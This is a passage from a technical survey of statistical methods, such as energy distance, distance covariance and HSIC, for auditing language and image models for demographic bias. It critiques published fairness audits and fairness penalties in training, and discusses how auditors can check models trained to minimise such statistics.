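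Du and colleagues measured how much answers vary when the same input is sent twice. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) includes a similar check on 500 emergency records. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) account for this variation in their statistic for speech models. They had a speech synthesiser read 120 sentences in ten speaking styles and 24 voices, which varied in gender, age and accent. For closed models, their statistic is the average cosine distance between responses to the same sentence in two voices, minus the average distance between responses to repeated renderings in one voice.

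That difference is half an energy distance if the repeated renderings come equally from both voices. If they come only from the voice whose responses vary more, the noise floor is too high, and the difference can be zero or negative even when the two voices receive different responses.

### Roles assigned to a model

Rauba and colleagues calculated energy distances between answers, but they varied the role a model was told to play rather than a protected attribute. They asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected the four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged.

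Their main method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, starts with equal numbers of answers to the original and altered prompts. It computes the cosine similarity between each pair of answers to the original prompt, and between each answer to the original prompt and each answer to the altered one. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities, which is zero when their distributions are identical. To get a p-value, the method repeatedly shuffles the answers, not the similarities, and recomputes the divergence each time.

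Comparing whole distributions detects some differences that an average cosine misses. In the earlier circle example, with group A at 0° and 180° and group B at 90° and 270°, similarities within A are 1 or −1, while those between the groups are all 0. But the method never uses the similarities among the altered answers, so it can miss a difference depending on which group is treated as the original. Suppose women's answers are spread evenly around the circle and every man's answer is at the same point. The similarity between a woman's answer and a man's then has the same distribution as the similarity between two women's answers, so the divergence is zero apart from noise if women are the original group, but large if men are. An audit of women and men has no natural original group, so the auditor would have to run the test both ways. Energy distance treats the groups symmetrically and detects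 this difference whichever group comes first.

Rauba and colleagues also ran the experiment with other measures, including Euclidean energy distance. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Role | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.20 | 0.06* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.05* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.22 | 0.04* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.21 | 0.07* |
| Comedian | 0.31 | 0.30* |
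| Robot from the future | 0.22 | 0.05* |
| Conference reviewer | 0.30* | 0.15* |
| Child | 0.31* | 0.36* |

They conclude that the measures mostly agree about which changes are significant. The table shows that the measures mostly agree on the size of the shifts, but not on the decisions, since the energy test rejects for all eight roles and the divergence test for only two. The energy test probably rejects more often because it is more powerful here. Asking a model to act as a doctor plausibly changes its answers a little, in which case the null hypothesis is false for that role too. Both the child and doctor roles have small p-values, but the energy distance for the child role is six times as large.

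The results depended as much on the encoder as on the statistic. In the encoder comparison, the divergence test rejected the null hypothesis for three of eight roles with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings and for all eight with each of three other encoders. The results also depended on prompt length, with five roles significant at 200 tokens and none at 800 or 900. An audit may therefore find less when a name is at the top of a long document than when the same name is in a short question.

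One of the experiments by Rauba and colleagues comes closer to a protected attribute. They changed details in patient descriptions and asked models for advice on heart disease. They classed name changes, along with other medically irrelevant changes, as ones that should make no difference. But they report one false-positive rate for all such changes, so the effect of the name alone is unknown.

### Comparing the claims in answers

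Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, compare answers without using embeddings. In their method, FiSCo, a language model splits each answer into separate claims and checks whether another answer supports each of them. The similarity of two answers is the share of claims, counted in both directions, that the other answer supports.

FiSCo's similarity measure can preserve details that an encoder blurs. In one example, a female software engineer plans a master's degree in computer science, and a male mechanical engineer plans one in engineering management. BERTScore, an embedding-based similarity measure, gives the two sentences 0.95 out of 1, while FiSCo gives them 0.27. On 383 comparisons that people had labelled, FiSCo agreed with the human judgement 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the best embedding method. The human judgements were not very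 consistent, with a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of about 0.4.

FiSCo then subtracts the average similarity within groups from the average similarity between groups. If distance is one minus similarity, the result is minus half the unbiased energy distance. Nobody has shown that this distance has negative type, so the statistic could miss some differences between groups, as it can with edit distance.

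With ten answers per group, there are 100 pairs between groups and 90 within them, all built from 20 answers. Xu and colleagues put the similarities into Welch's t-test, which treats them as independent. This is pseudoreplication, but for this statistic it does less damage than one might expect. An unusual answer lowers the between-group and within-group averages by the same amount, so its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the answers are independent and come from the same distribution, what remains is uncorrelated from one pair to the next. The t-test's standard error is then, if anything, too large. (The earlier t-test of whether women's answers resemble each other more than men's do has no such cancellation, which is why it rejects so often.)

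Even so, FiSCo gave many false positives in its own validation. For each of 82 questions, GPT-4o produced two sets of ten answers for one persona and a third set for a different persona. FiSCo wrongly reported a difference between the two sets for the same persona 37% of the time in the gender questions, 33% for age and 34% for race, far above the 5% that its threshold allows. Since shared answers don't explain this, the answers within a set may have resembled each other for reasons unrelated to the persona, as would happen if, for example, GPT-4o wrote all ten in one response. A permutation test that shuffled individual answers would fail in the same way.

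The different personas also varied in more than the protected attribute. In a question about career planning, the woman was a recent graduate and the man had over ten years of experience. FiSCo detected about 75% of such differences, so it can detect large changes in content, but we can infer little from this about its power to detect a small effect of gender.

Xu and colleagues then tested nine models on prompts that differed only in a name or a stated age. The share of prompts with a significant gender difference ranged from 5% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 32% for Llama 3 8B. For race, the highest share was 37%, for Mistral 7B. They recommend larger models based on these figures, although Llama 3 70B did worse than Llama 3 8B on age and race.

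Claude 3 Sonnet's 5% for gender is what we would expect from a model that ignored names. Only one of the 27 published shares, Mistral 7B's for race, exceeds the matching false-alarm rate from the validation. Those rates may not apply to the published shares, because the validation answers came from a different procedure. An auditor could measure the false-alarm rate directly by splitting the women's names in half and running the same test between the halves.

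### Guessing a library patron's group from the reply

Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, tested whether a classifier could predict an email sender's sex or race from a model's reply. They gave three open models emails addressed to a librarian, varying the sender's name. The names covered two sexes and six racial or ethnic categories in equal numbers. Each model wrote 2,500 replies as an academic librarian and 2,500 as a public librarian, in five runs of 500 for each role.

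Wang and colleagues used a simple embedding that represented each reply by the weighted frequencies of the 50 most common content words. They trained three kinds of classifier on four runs and tested them on the fifth, rotating through all five, then used a t-test to compare the five accuracies with chance at a corrected threshold of 0.0056. The test can detect only differences that a classifier learns from those 50 words. The researchers describe it as a first screen that can't assess the replies' accuracy or helpfulness.

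For sex, only Llama-3.1 8B in the academic setting gave a significant result. Logistic regression predicted the sender's sex correctly 53.6% of the time and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, 55.8%, while a small neural network did not do significantly better than chance. The result came from the word "dear", which Llama used with the sender's name to open 66.1% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men.

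These figures imply that a rule that guesses "woman" whenever a reply opens this way, and "man" otherwise, would be right 58.9% of the time, more often than any of the three classifiers. A classifier's accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on how different the replies are.

None of the 18 tests for race was significant, and Wang and colleagues report no detectable differentiation. The largest result makes that conclusion less secure than it looks. XGBoost on Ministral 8B in the public setting scored 3.1 percentage points above the chance level of 16.7%. If the 2,500 predictions are independent, the standard error is about 0.75 points, which puts the result about four standard errors above chance. A t-test on only five numbers requires about 5.4 estimated standard errors to reach significance at this threshold. Cross-validated predictions are not fully independent, so four standard errors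 may overstate the evidence. A permutation test that retrained the classifier after each shuffle would be more reliable.

### Tone in career advice

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) scored models' answers instead of embedding them. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B 30 requests for career advice, each preceded by a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Age, gender and nationality each had two values, which made eight identities. Each model answered every request once for each identity and never refused.

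Software scored each answer for sentiment, hedging, politeness and negative tone. For each score, the researchers compared all 28 pairs of identities using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with answers matched by request. They report that GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women (p = 0.012), and that Llama was less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men (p = 0.047).

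The hedging gap is small in absolute terms. The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but every reported average is a multiple of 1/30, as counts averaged over 30 answers would be. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedging expressions in 30 answers to the younger men and 12 in 30 answers to the older women.

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues ran 224 tests (four scores, 28 pairs and two models) and chose not to correct their p-values. If identity made no difference, about 11 tests would be expected to have p-values below 0.05. None of the largest gaps the paper lists has a p-value near the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0002. The paper fairly describes its findings as a source of hypotheses, but the abstract's reference to "systematic" disparities overstates the evidence.

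An auditor could have used a single energy or distance-covariance test per model to check whether the answers depended on identity at all. The auditor would embed all 240 answers, code the eight identities, and shuffle the identities among the eight answers to each request. With only 30 requests, this test might well have found nothing either, but there would have been one chance of a false positive per model instead of 112. If the test rejected independence, the auditor could then look at particular scores.

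### Chest X-ray models

Image audits usually examine a model's internal embeddings. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) used 8,950 images from a public hospital dataset to study six CLIP-based models, which are trained to give an X-ray and its written report similar embeddings. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most, and found no clear pattern when they coloured the points by sex, race and age.

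They then trained three simple classifiers to predict the attributes from the full embeddings. The table shows the range of AUCs across the six models. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

| Attribute | Linear classifier | Nearest neighbours | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.59–0.98 | 0.56–0.89 | 0.86–0.97 |
| Race | 0.45–0.82 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.67–0.80 |
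| Age | 0.65–0.87 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.77–0.84 |

The plots can show little difference between groups that a classifier separates well, because many tiny differences add up. Suppose two groups' averages differ by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 1,000 independent coordinates. A plot of any two coordinates would show the groups almost completely overlapping. But over all 1,000 coordinates, the averages are 3.2 standard deviations apart, and a linear classifier can reach an AUC of about 0.99. An energy test would also detect the difference easily, since the energy distance is about 0.22 and its sampling noise with 100 images per group is about 0.02. When Sourget and colleagues compared the groups' average embeddings, they found a similar pattern of small differences spread over many dimensions.

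An energy test might work less well for some models. On MedCLIP embeddings, the linear classifier predicted sex with an AUC of 0.59, while the neural network reached 0.94. If the linear classifier was well trained, most of the information about sex lies outside the difference in averages, and energy tests have little power to detect such information in high dimensions. But another model's linear classifier scored 0.45 for race, worse than guessing, so some of these classifiers may have been poorly trained. The nearest-neighbour results for race were all close to 0.5, which suggests that tests based on nearest neighbours would also perform poorly.

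Neural networks recovered patients' sex better than their age from every model, but the models' accuracy at detecting disease varied more with age than with sex. Sourget and colleagues caution that an attribute may not influence the diagnosis even if it can be recovered.

Other researchers have seen group differences in PCA plots of chest X-ray embeddings. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) plots 3,000 patients, 1,000 from each of three racial groups. Sex differences appear clearly along the first PCA direction, and racial differences appear mainly along the third and fourth. The model's final disease scores show no obvious pattern. Whether a plot reveals an attribute may therefore depend on the model.

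*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, rather than visual inspection, to compare groups along each of the first three PCA directions. This test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, whereas energy distance in one dimension uses the area under the squared gap. Ten of twelve comparisons by sex and race were significant for a large pretrained "foundation" model, compared with four of twelve for a model trained on the CheXpert dataset. The researchers repeated the analysis with one scan per patient to rule out repeat scans of the same person as the cause.

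Like other tests that examine each coordinate separately, this one misses differences in how the directions vary together and any difference in the directions left out. The study focuses on the first three directions because they mainly capture differences related to disease, so a group difference there is more relevant to diagnosis than one elsewhere. The number of significant tests is a crude measure of dependence because it also grows with the number of patients.

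These image comparisons are less controlled than swapping the name in an email prompt, because an auditor can't change the sex of a patient in an X-ray without changing the body in the picture. The groups of patients may also differ in age and illness. Testing whether embeddings depend on sex among patients with the same diagnosis would require a conditional test, which is more difficult.

### Distributional tests compared with single scores

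Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison when validating FiSCo, applying several methods to the same sets of answers. The ranges cover the gender, age and race questions.

| Method | Differences detected between personas | False alarms for the same persona |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 1–6% | 0% |
| Sentiment score | 26–33% | 4–10% |
| Cosine similarity of paired answers | 17–67% | 2–42% |
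| FiSCo | 75–76% | 33–37% |

The toxicity score detected almost nothing because few answers were offensive. Sentiment missed about 70% of the differences, even though the personas had very different careers. FiSCo detected the most differences of the four methods, but partly because it rejects the null hypothesis more often in general. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate gives about 40 percentage points for FiSCo on each attribute, 16 to 29 for sentiment and 15 to 45 for cosine similarity. Cosine similarity scored higher than FiSCo on the gender questions.

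The career-advice audits show that a single score can also work very well. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues measured tone in 30 answers per identity and found no differences that would remain significant after correction for multiple testing. Born and colleagues measured recommended salaries in 20,000 answers per model and found a significant gender gap in every model. The second audit had far more data, and recommended salary is much closer to the content of the advice than tone is.

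In the library replies, Llama's use of "Dear" differed between women and men by 17.7 percentage points, or about nine standard errors. On the same replies, the best classifier, which used all 50 words, scored less than six standard errors above chance. Counting salutations was therefore the stronger test, but Wang and colleagues knew to count them only because the classifiers had first found a difference.

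## Models trained to make the test statistic small

Developers can use distance covariance to train a model as well as to audit one. They add the statistic to the training loss so that the model learns its task while keeping its embeddings or predictions nearly independent of a protected attribute. Such penalties have reduced disparities on several benchmarks. But a model trained to make a statistic small can pass a test based on that statistic even when the attribute can still be predicted from its embeddings.

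### The penalised objective

With a distance covariance penalty, training minimises

task loss + λ × dCov²(Z, A),

where Z is the model's embedding or prediction, A is the protected attribute and λ is the weight of the penalty. HSIC can take the place of dCov², since the two differ only in the distance they use.

If the attribute helps with the task, some dependence normally remains at any finite λ, because training stops removing it once doing so would raise the task loss by more than it lowers the weighted penalty. To choose λ, Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, suggest starting near the ratio of the unpenalised model's loss to its penalty, then comparing several values on validation data. They advise against choosing λ by p-value, which depends heavily on sample size. Huang and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Fairness Gaps*, instead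 raise λ during training by repeatedly adding a multiple of the current penalty, an estimate of dCov² that is never negative, so λ never decreases.

The penalty can be low even when the dependence is strong. Training can halve dCov² by halving every embedding and keep the predictions the same by doubling the final layer's weights. The permutation p-value and the distance correlation would not change, so an auditor should ask for those instead of the final value of the penalty.

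Training usually computes distances only within small batches of data. With the unbiased estimate, the average over random batches equals the population value, so small batches make training noisier without changing its target. Huang and Liu use the biased estimate. With 64 examples per group, the bias adds about 3% of the average distance between examples to the estimated energy distance, and training can reduce this bias by moving all the examples closer together.

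Huang and Liu prove a bound that they say indicates the batch size needed for a given accuracy. The probability of an error larger than ε is at most

C/n + n C_ε exp(−√(n/log n)),

where C and C_ε are unspecified constants. At n = 128 the second term is about 0.75 C_ε, so the bound gives little guidance for ordinary batches unless C_ε is known to be small.

### Results on standard benchmarks

*Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty to embeddings from a small network trained on top of a frozen encoder. The penalty conditions on the true label, so it targets separation instead of unconditional independence. The method also subtracts the distance covariance between embedding and label from the loss, which rewards informative embeddings. The table compares ordinary training with this method, in percentages. The score gap is the largest difference between the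 groups' cumulative distributions of predicted scores.

| Dataset and task | Attribute | Accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios, occupation | Gender | 79.8 → 77.9 | 15.6 → 9.0 | 6.7 → 6.2 |
| MOJI, sentiment of tweets | Dialect | 71.2 → 74.6 | 39.0 → 10.5 | 39.9 → 8.4 |
| CelebA, wavy hair | Gender | 83.5 → 80.1 | 29.1 → 3.5 | 48.1 → 18.0 |
| Adult, income | Sex | 77.7 → 79.2 | 3.6 → 3.4 | 12.5 → 7.3 |

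The method ranked first or second among fairness methods in 30 of 48 comparisons. On Bias in Bios, the adversarial method CFair did better on all three measures. On Adult, the penalised model was more accurate than the ordinary one, but the penalised model is a deep network and the ordinary one is a logistic regression, so the higher accuracy may not be due to the penalty.

An auditor who tests these embeddings for unconditional independence should expect to reject it. In MOJI's training data, 80% of the tweets in African-American English are happy and 80% of those in Standard American English are sad. An embedding that contained only the sentiment label would satisfy separation, but it could still be used to guess the dialect correctly 80% of the time.

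The conditional penalty also gives rare labels very little weight. It weights each label by the number of ways to choose four of its examples from the batch, so an occupation with 20 biographies counts 23 times as much as one with 10. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the guarantee weak for rare classes.

Huang and Liu apply a distance covariance penalty to a model's predictions instead of its embeddings. On UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, the penalty reduced the gender gap in predicted age group from 18.9 to 12.1 percentage points, while accuracy rose from 80.8% to 81.4%. For race, a competing method called FERMI had higher accuracy and a slightly smaller gap. However, on CelebA the penalty added only one minute to a 45-minute training run, while FERMI took more than six hours.

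The penalty can still leave a large gap. In Huang and Liu's model for predicting whether CelebA faces were labelled attractive, it reduced the gender gap from 39.7 to 24.1 points, and a test on a few hundred images would easily detect the gap that remained.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares HSIC and MMD penalties with one based on the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, which uses the same three average similarities as MMD but combines their logarithms. The penalties were tested on three tabular datasets, each with gender and with race as the protected attribute. In all six cases, the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty left a smaller gap in positive predictions between groups than HSIC did, though several differences were small relative to the variation between runs. HSIC had higher accuracy in two of the six.

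For gender on the Adult dataset, the HSIC penalty reduced the gap in positive predictions from 16.5 to 2.7 points but increased the gap in true-positive rates from 8.4 to 18.5 points. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty reduced both gaps. A developer who optimises one fairness measure therefore has to check the others.

### Penalties for intersecting attributes

Adding up a separate penalty for each attribute can miss disparities between combined groups. Suppose a model approves young women and older men, and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, approval is independent of gender and independent of age, so both penalties are zero.

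Lee and colleagues avoid this by joining the attributes into one vector before computing the distance covariance. If gender and age are each coded 0 or 1, the joint penalty in this example is 0.07. But a model that approved all women and no men would have a penalty of 0.18. The penalty therefore does less to discourage the intersectional disparity, even though group completely determines approval in both cases. If age were instead measured in years, it would dominate the distances between people.

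They also tried joint distance covariance, an existing measure that includes dependence among the attributes themselves, which no change to the model's predictions can remove. On COMPAS, a reoffending dataset in which age and ethnicity are related, this measure never fell below about 0.006, and the fairness results became unstable at high weights.

The concatenated penalty fell much further than another measure of the same disparity. The table shows Lee and colleagues' validation results on COMPAS, with gender, ethnicity and age as the protected attributes. The ranked probability score measures prediction error, so lower is better.

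| Weight λ | Prediction error | Distance covariance | Share of prediction variance between subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2152 | 0.0133 | 34% |
| 20 | 0.2193 | 0.0005 | 17% |
| 80 | 0.2239 | 0.0004 | 9% |

At a weight of 20, the penalty had fallen by 96%, but the share of variance between subgroups had only halved. This may be partly because small groups contribute little to distance covariance. As the weight rose from 20 to 80, the penalty barely changed while the subgroup averages kept converging, so the penalty's value was a poor guide to how much disparity remained.

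### FairerCLIP and FairSplit

CLIP models match images with text, so they can classify an image by finding the closest text description. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) adjusts the image and text embeddings after CLIP has been trained. Its objective rewards dependence on the label and agreement between image and text, and penalises dependence on the protected attribute. It solves for the image and text adjustments in turn with an exact formula, which made training 4 to 10 times faster than with earlier methods.

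Their dependence measure, a simplified HSIC, sums squared covariances between each coordinate of the adjusted embedding and functions of the attribute. With two groups, it is therefore zero whenever the groups' average embeddings are equal, however much the distributions differ otherwise. This contradicts their description of the measure as zero only under independence.

*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides the coordinates of an embedding into a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, and a Sensitive Space, which it does not. A coordinate goes into the Fair Space if it varies less within classes than within protected groups. Training then lowers the HSIC between the Fair Space and the attribute, and raises it for the Sensitive Space.

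Their theorem bounds the largest difference between groups in the model's average outputs before it picks a class. The bound grows with the square roots of the HSIC and the number of coordinates in the Fair Space. The theorem applies to classifiers with a linear final layer and uses a linear-kernel HSIC, which also compares only averages. The training penalty instead uses a Gaussian kernel, which can in principle detect any difference between groups.

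In predicting attractiveness on CelebA, FairSplit reduced the gender gap in positive predictions from 52.8 to 18.3 points, while average precision fell from 84.5% to 80.4%. The best competing method left a gap of 20.4 points at almost the same precision. Applying the HSIC penalty to the whole embedding left a gap of 26.6 points, so dividing the embedding helped. On Adult, FairSplit left a gap of 1.0 point, compared with 0.7 for one competitor.

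The penalty needs accurate group labels. When Shkabrii and colleagues flipped 30% of the gender labels at random, the improvement disappeared. This fits the earlier calculation for inferred attributes, since errors at that rate shrink the measured energy distance between equal-sized groups to 16% of its true size.

### Recovering the attribute after the penalty

Shkabrii and colleagues also froze the trained models and fitted new classifiers to predict the protected attribute. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group, as a percentage. The network has two hidden layers, and the ranges cover four prediction tasks.

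| Data and attribute | Random guessing | Ordinary training, linear | FairSplit, linear | FairSplit, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 50 | 71.7 | 60.5 | 78.5 |
| UTKFace, race | 33 | 69.4 | 48.9 | 60.6 |
| COMPAS, sex and age | 25 | 45.1 | 25.3 | 35.2 |
| CelebA with CLIP, gender | 50 | 98–99 | 50–64 | 89–97 |
| CelebA with ResNet-18, gender | 50 | 85.7 | 88.2 | 94.5 |

With frozen CLIP features, a linear classifier lost most of its ability to predict gender, but a neural network recovered almost all of it. On Adult, a neural network predicted sex about as well from the Fair Space as from the ordinary embedding (79.1%). With ResNet-18, even a linear classifier predicted gender slightly better from the Fair Space than from the ordinary embedding, although the gap in positive predictions had fallen by about two-thirds. So a model's predictions can become much more equal while gender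 remains as easy to predict from its embeddings as before.

If an embedding predicts a label that is related to the attribute, some recovery of the attribute is unavoidable. On Adult, the share of people with high incomes differs by 19.8 points between the sexes, so a classifier that knew only the true income label would predict sex with a balanced accuracy of 59.9%. The linear classifier's 60.5% is barely higher than that, but the network reached 78.5%. For attractiveness on CelebA, where the groups differ by 40 points, the label alone would give 70%, far below the network's 94.5%.

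The Gaussian kernel should have detected these differences with unlimited data and a large enough weight. But a Gaussian HSIC mostly compares group averages when distances are concentrated or small compared with the kernel's width. Training can then make the penalty small by matching those averages while leaving other differences in place. This would explain the CLIP results, though Shkabrii and colleagues do not test this explanation. An energy test on a few hundred of those embeddings might also fail to reject for the same reason.

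Shi and colleagues also train a new classifier on frozen embeddings, but theirs performs the original task. For wavy hair, the gap in true-positive rates rose from 3.5 to 5.5 points, compared with 29.1 for ordinary training. This is good evidence that developers can reuse the embeddings for the same task and keep most of the benefit. It doesn't show how well someone could recover gender from the embeddings.

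### Auditing a penalised model

The test should use people whose data was not used in training. Suppose a developer has embeddings of 100 men and 100 women, all drawn from the same distribution, with 1,000 independent standard normal coordinates. The developer shifts all the men's embeddings to make the two sample averages equal. A permutation test of averages on the same data now gives p = 1. But the shift, which is about 4.5 units long, reflects only sampling noise. Applying it to new men's embeddings creates an energy distance of about 0.45 between the groups, far above the sampling noise of about 0.02, so a test on new data would reject independence.

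Validation data has a similar problem if the developer used it to choose λ, because the chosen model may have a low statistic on that data partly by luck. The auditor therefore needs data that the developer used neither to train the model nor to choose λ.

New data does not help if the test misses the same kinds of dependence as the penalty. Replacing HSIC with an energy test may not be enough, since in high dimensions both can come close to comparing averages. A test based on balls or nearest neighbours differs more from HSIC, though it has its own weaknesses. If the developer penalised embeddings of a chatbot's answers, the auditor can embed the answers with another encoder. The auditor should record the choice of test in advance but not tell the developer until training is finished.

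A classifier trained after the model is fixed is a more demanding check, because the developer could not optimise against it. The auditor should try both linear and nonlinear classifiers, and report their held-out accuracy alongside baseline accuracies from the true label alone and from an unpenalised model. Failing to recover the attribute is weaker evidence when training data is scarce. The CelebA training set has about 146,000 images, and an auditor with a few hundred might find much less.

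## What a detected dependence says about fairness

If a model's embeddings are independent of gender, so is any decision computed from them alone. Shi and colleagues point out that this holds even for a predictor trained later for another purpose. This is the firmest link between a distributional test and fairness, but it requires exact independence, which no finite sample can establish.

Even if embeddings alone are independent of a protected attribute, a company that combines them with other data about a person can't rely on that independence. Suppose an embedding is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for both women and men, and an employer holds a second number, also 0 or 1, that matches the embedding for women and differs from it for men. Each number is independent of gender, but the employer can determine a person's gender by comparing the two.

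### When a small difference becomes a large gap

Suppose a model outputs 0 for every woman and ε for every man. The average distance is ε between groups and zero within them, so the energy distance is 2ε, which can be as small as we like. But a rule that approves outputs above ε/2 approves every man and no woman.

Distance correlation reveals the problem in this case because it equals 1 for every ε. It no longer does if the embedding has a second coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and the same distribution in both groups. With ε = 0.1, the energy distance is then about 0.02 and the distance correlation about 0.009, even though a rule that uses only the first coordinate still separates the groups perfectly.

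A small energy distance does limit the gap for scores that change gradually. Suppose the output is a single number x, and someone computes a score h(x) from it. With F and G as the shares of women's and men's outputs at or below x, the difference in average score is the integral of h′(x)(G(x) − F(x)). Energy distance is twice the integral of (F − G)², so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E h(X) − E h(Y)| ≤ M × √(energy distance / 2), where M² = ∫ h′(x)² dx.

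A score that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over an interval of width w has M = 1/√w, so the bound for outputs at 0 and ε is √(ε/w). With ε = 0.01 and w = 1, the bound allows the average scores to differ by at most 0.1, and they differ by 0.01. If the whole rise happens between 0 and ε, the bound and the gap are both 1. A hard cut-off has an infinite M, so the bound does not limit the gap.

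Shi and colleagues prove a version of this bound for embeddings of any dimension. If a share p of the answers goes to women, the gap is at most M√dCov²/(2p(1 − p)), which for two groups is the same as the bound above. M is now the size of h in the space of functions that the distance kernel generates, and this space becomes more restrictive as the dimension grows. In three dimensions, M depends on second derivatives, so it is not finite for scores made of flat pieces joined at a crease, such as those that many neural networks compute.

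For hard decisions, Shi and colleagues add a term for the error in approximating the decision with a smooth score. Suppose the energy distance between two groups' outputs is 0.0002, and the smooth score replaces the cut-off with a straight rise of width 0.1 centred on it. The smooth score contributes at most 0.032 to the gap. If 3% of each group's outputs fall within the rise, the approximation error adds at most 0.03, so approval rates differ by no more than about 6 percentage points. The guarantee is therefore useful when few people are close to the cut-off.

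The bound is for decision rules that nobody has written yet. An auditor who already knows the rule can compare its decisions directly and doesn't need this analysis.

### Significance and size

With enough answers, a test will reject independence over a difference that nobody would notice. Under independence, the energy distance estimate that includes self-distances has an average noise level of 2Δ/n, where n is the number of answers per group and Δ is the average distance between two answers. A true energy distance of 0.001Δ is half the noise level when n is 1,000, and the test will usually miss it. When n is 20,000, it is ten times the noise level, and the test will usually reject independence.

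Park, Choi and Jeon (2025), in *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?*, tested samples of this size. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 32,084 hotel reviews and about 42,000 sentences from three other datasets at five settings of the model's randomness, and embedded both the originals and the paraphrases. They compared the two sets of embeddings with four tests: an energy test, a test that counts points in balls, and two tests of averages. All four rejected the hypothesis of no difference in all 20 comparisons. The energy test gave p = 0.005 every time, the lowest value that 199 shuffles allow.

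They also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the same originals a second time, and expected no difference between the two sets of paraphrases. The energy test rejected in 15 of 20 comparisons, 14 of them again with p = 0.005. The ball test also rejected in 15, and the two tests of averages in 15 and 16. So the p-values mostly did not distinguish the difference between people and GPT-3.5 from the difference between two runs of GPT-3.5.

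These tests rejected in 15 of 20 comparisons between the two runs, probably because the runs really differed, for example through an update to the model or a change in processing. Park and colleagues conclude instead that the tests reject too easily, and favour their own method, which compares how texts cluster. But sample size alone can't explain the rejections, because a permutation test would rarely reject at any sample size if the runs were identical. It would reject even less often here, since both sets paraphrase the same originals. Four of the five comparisons without a rejection fit this pattern, with p-values of 0.85 or more. Park and colleagues' own method also rejected in 24 of 80 comparisons between the two runs (30%), far more than the 5% expected if the runs were identical.

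Measures of size did better. For the hotel reviews, both distances the researchers computed between the cluster patterns were consistently smaller for the two runs than for the originals and paraphrases.

But a small effect on the embeddings can still matter to users. In the salary experiment by Born and colleagues, every model's gap between the salaries recommended for women and men was at least $1,594. In standard deviations, the smallest gap was 0.14. If the recommendations followed a bell curve, a gap of that size would account for only about a quarter of 1% of their variation, as measured by the Gini correlation. The share would probably be smaller still in an embedding that also reflects wording and tone.

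### Testing against a threshold

An auditor can ask whether dependence exceeds a chosen size instead of whether any exists. *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations* (Dette and Kroll, 2024) tests the null hypothesis that the distance correlation is at most Δ, where Δ now stands for the threshold. The paper cites the statistician John Tukey's argument that it is foolish to ask whether two effects differ at all, because they always differ "in some decimal place".

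Shuffling labels doesn't work for this null hypothesis, because shuffling produces independent data, while the hypothesis allows dependence up to Δ. Dette and Kroll instead recompute the distance correlation on the first 5% of the data, the first 10% and so on up to 95%. They combine the fluctuations in these values into a single number, V, and reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level if the estimate from the full sample exceeds Δ by more than 9.89V.

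If the estimate is 0.05 and V is 0.002, the test rejects every threshold below 0.05 − 9.89 × 0.002, or about 0.03. The auditor can report 0.03 as a lower limit on the dependence without correcting for trying several thresholds, because rejecting one threshold implies rejecting all lower ones. The answers should be in random order, because if the file lists all the women first, the early portions contain only one group and V is meaningless.

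The method's guarantee is asymptotic, and the method uses the biased estimate of distance correlation. When distances are highly concentrated, that estimate is about 1/√n for n answers in two equal groups, even under independence. With 200 answers, this is about 0.07, larger than many thresholds an auditor might choose. An audit with a few hundred high-dimensional embeddings is therefore outside the range in which the method is known to work.

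Statistics can't determine what Δ should be. Researchers often label correlations "small", "medium" or "large", but Dette and Kroll note that the cut-offs vary between disciplines. An auditor could plant a $1,000 salary difference, as in the earlier check of the encoder, and use the resulting distance correlation as Δ. Someone would still have to decide that $1,000 is the smallest gap that matters, and the same Δ might allow a much more harmful difference in medical advice. A developer who wants to pass has a reason to prefer a higher threshold than a user who might receive worse advice. The choice is therefore a value judgement, and the auditor should publish Δ and the reasons for choosing it before collecting the data.

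### Showing that a difference is small

A test on few answers rarely rejects independence, even when dependence exists, so failing to reject is not evidence of independence. To show that a difference is small, the auditor has to reverse the hypotheses. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) takes as its null hypothesis that the MMD between two groups is at least some margin θ. Rejecting this null is evidence that the groups are close, and the test controls the probability of declaring them close when they are not.

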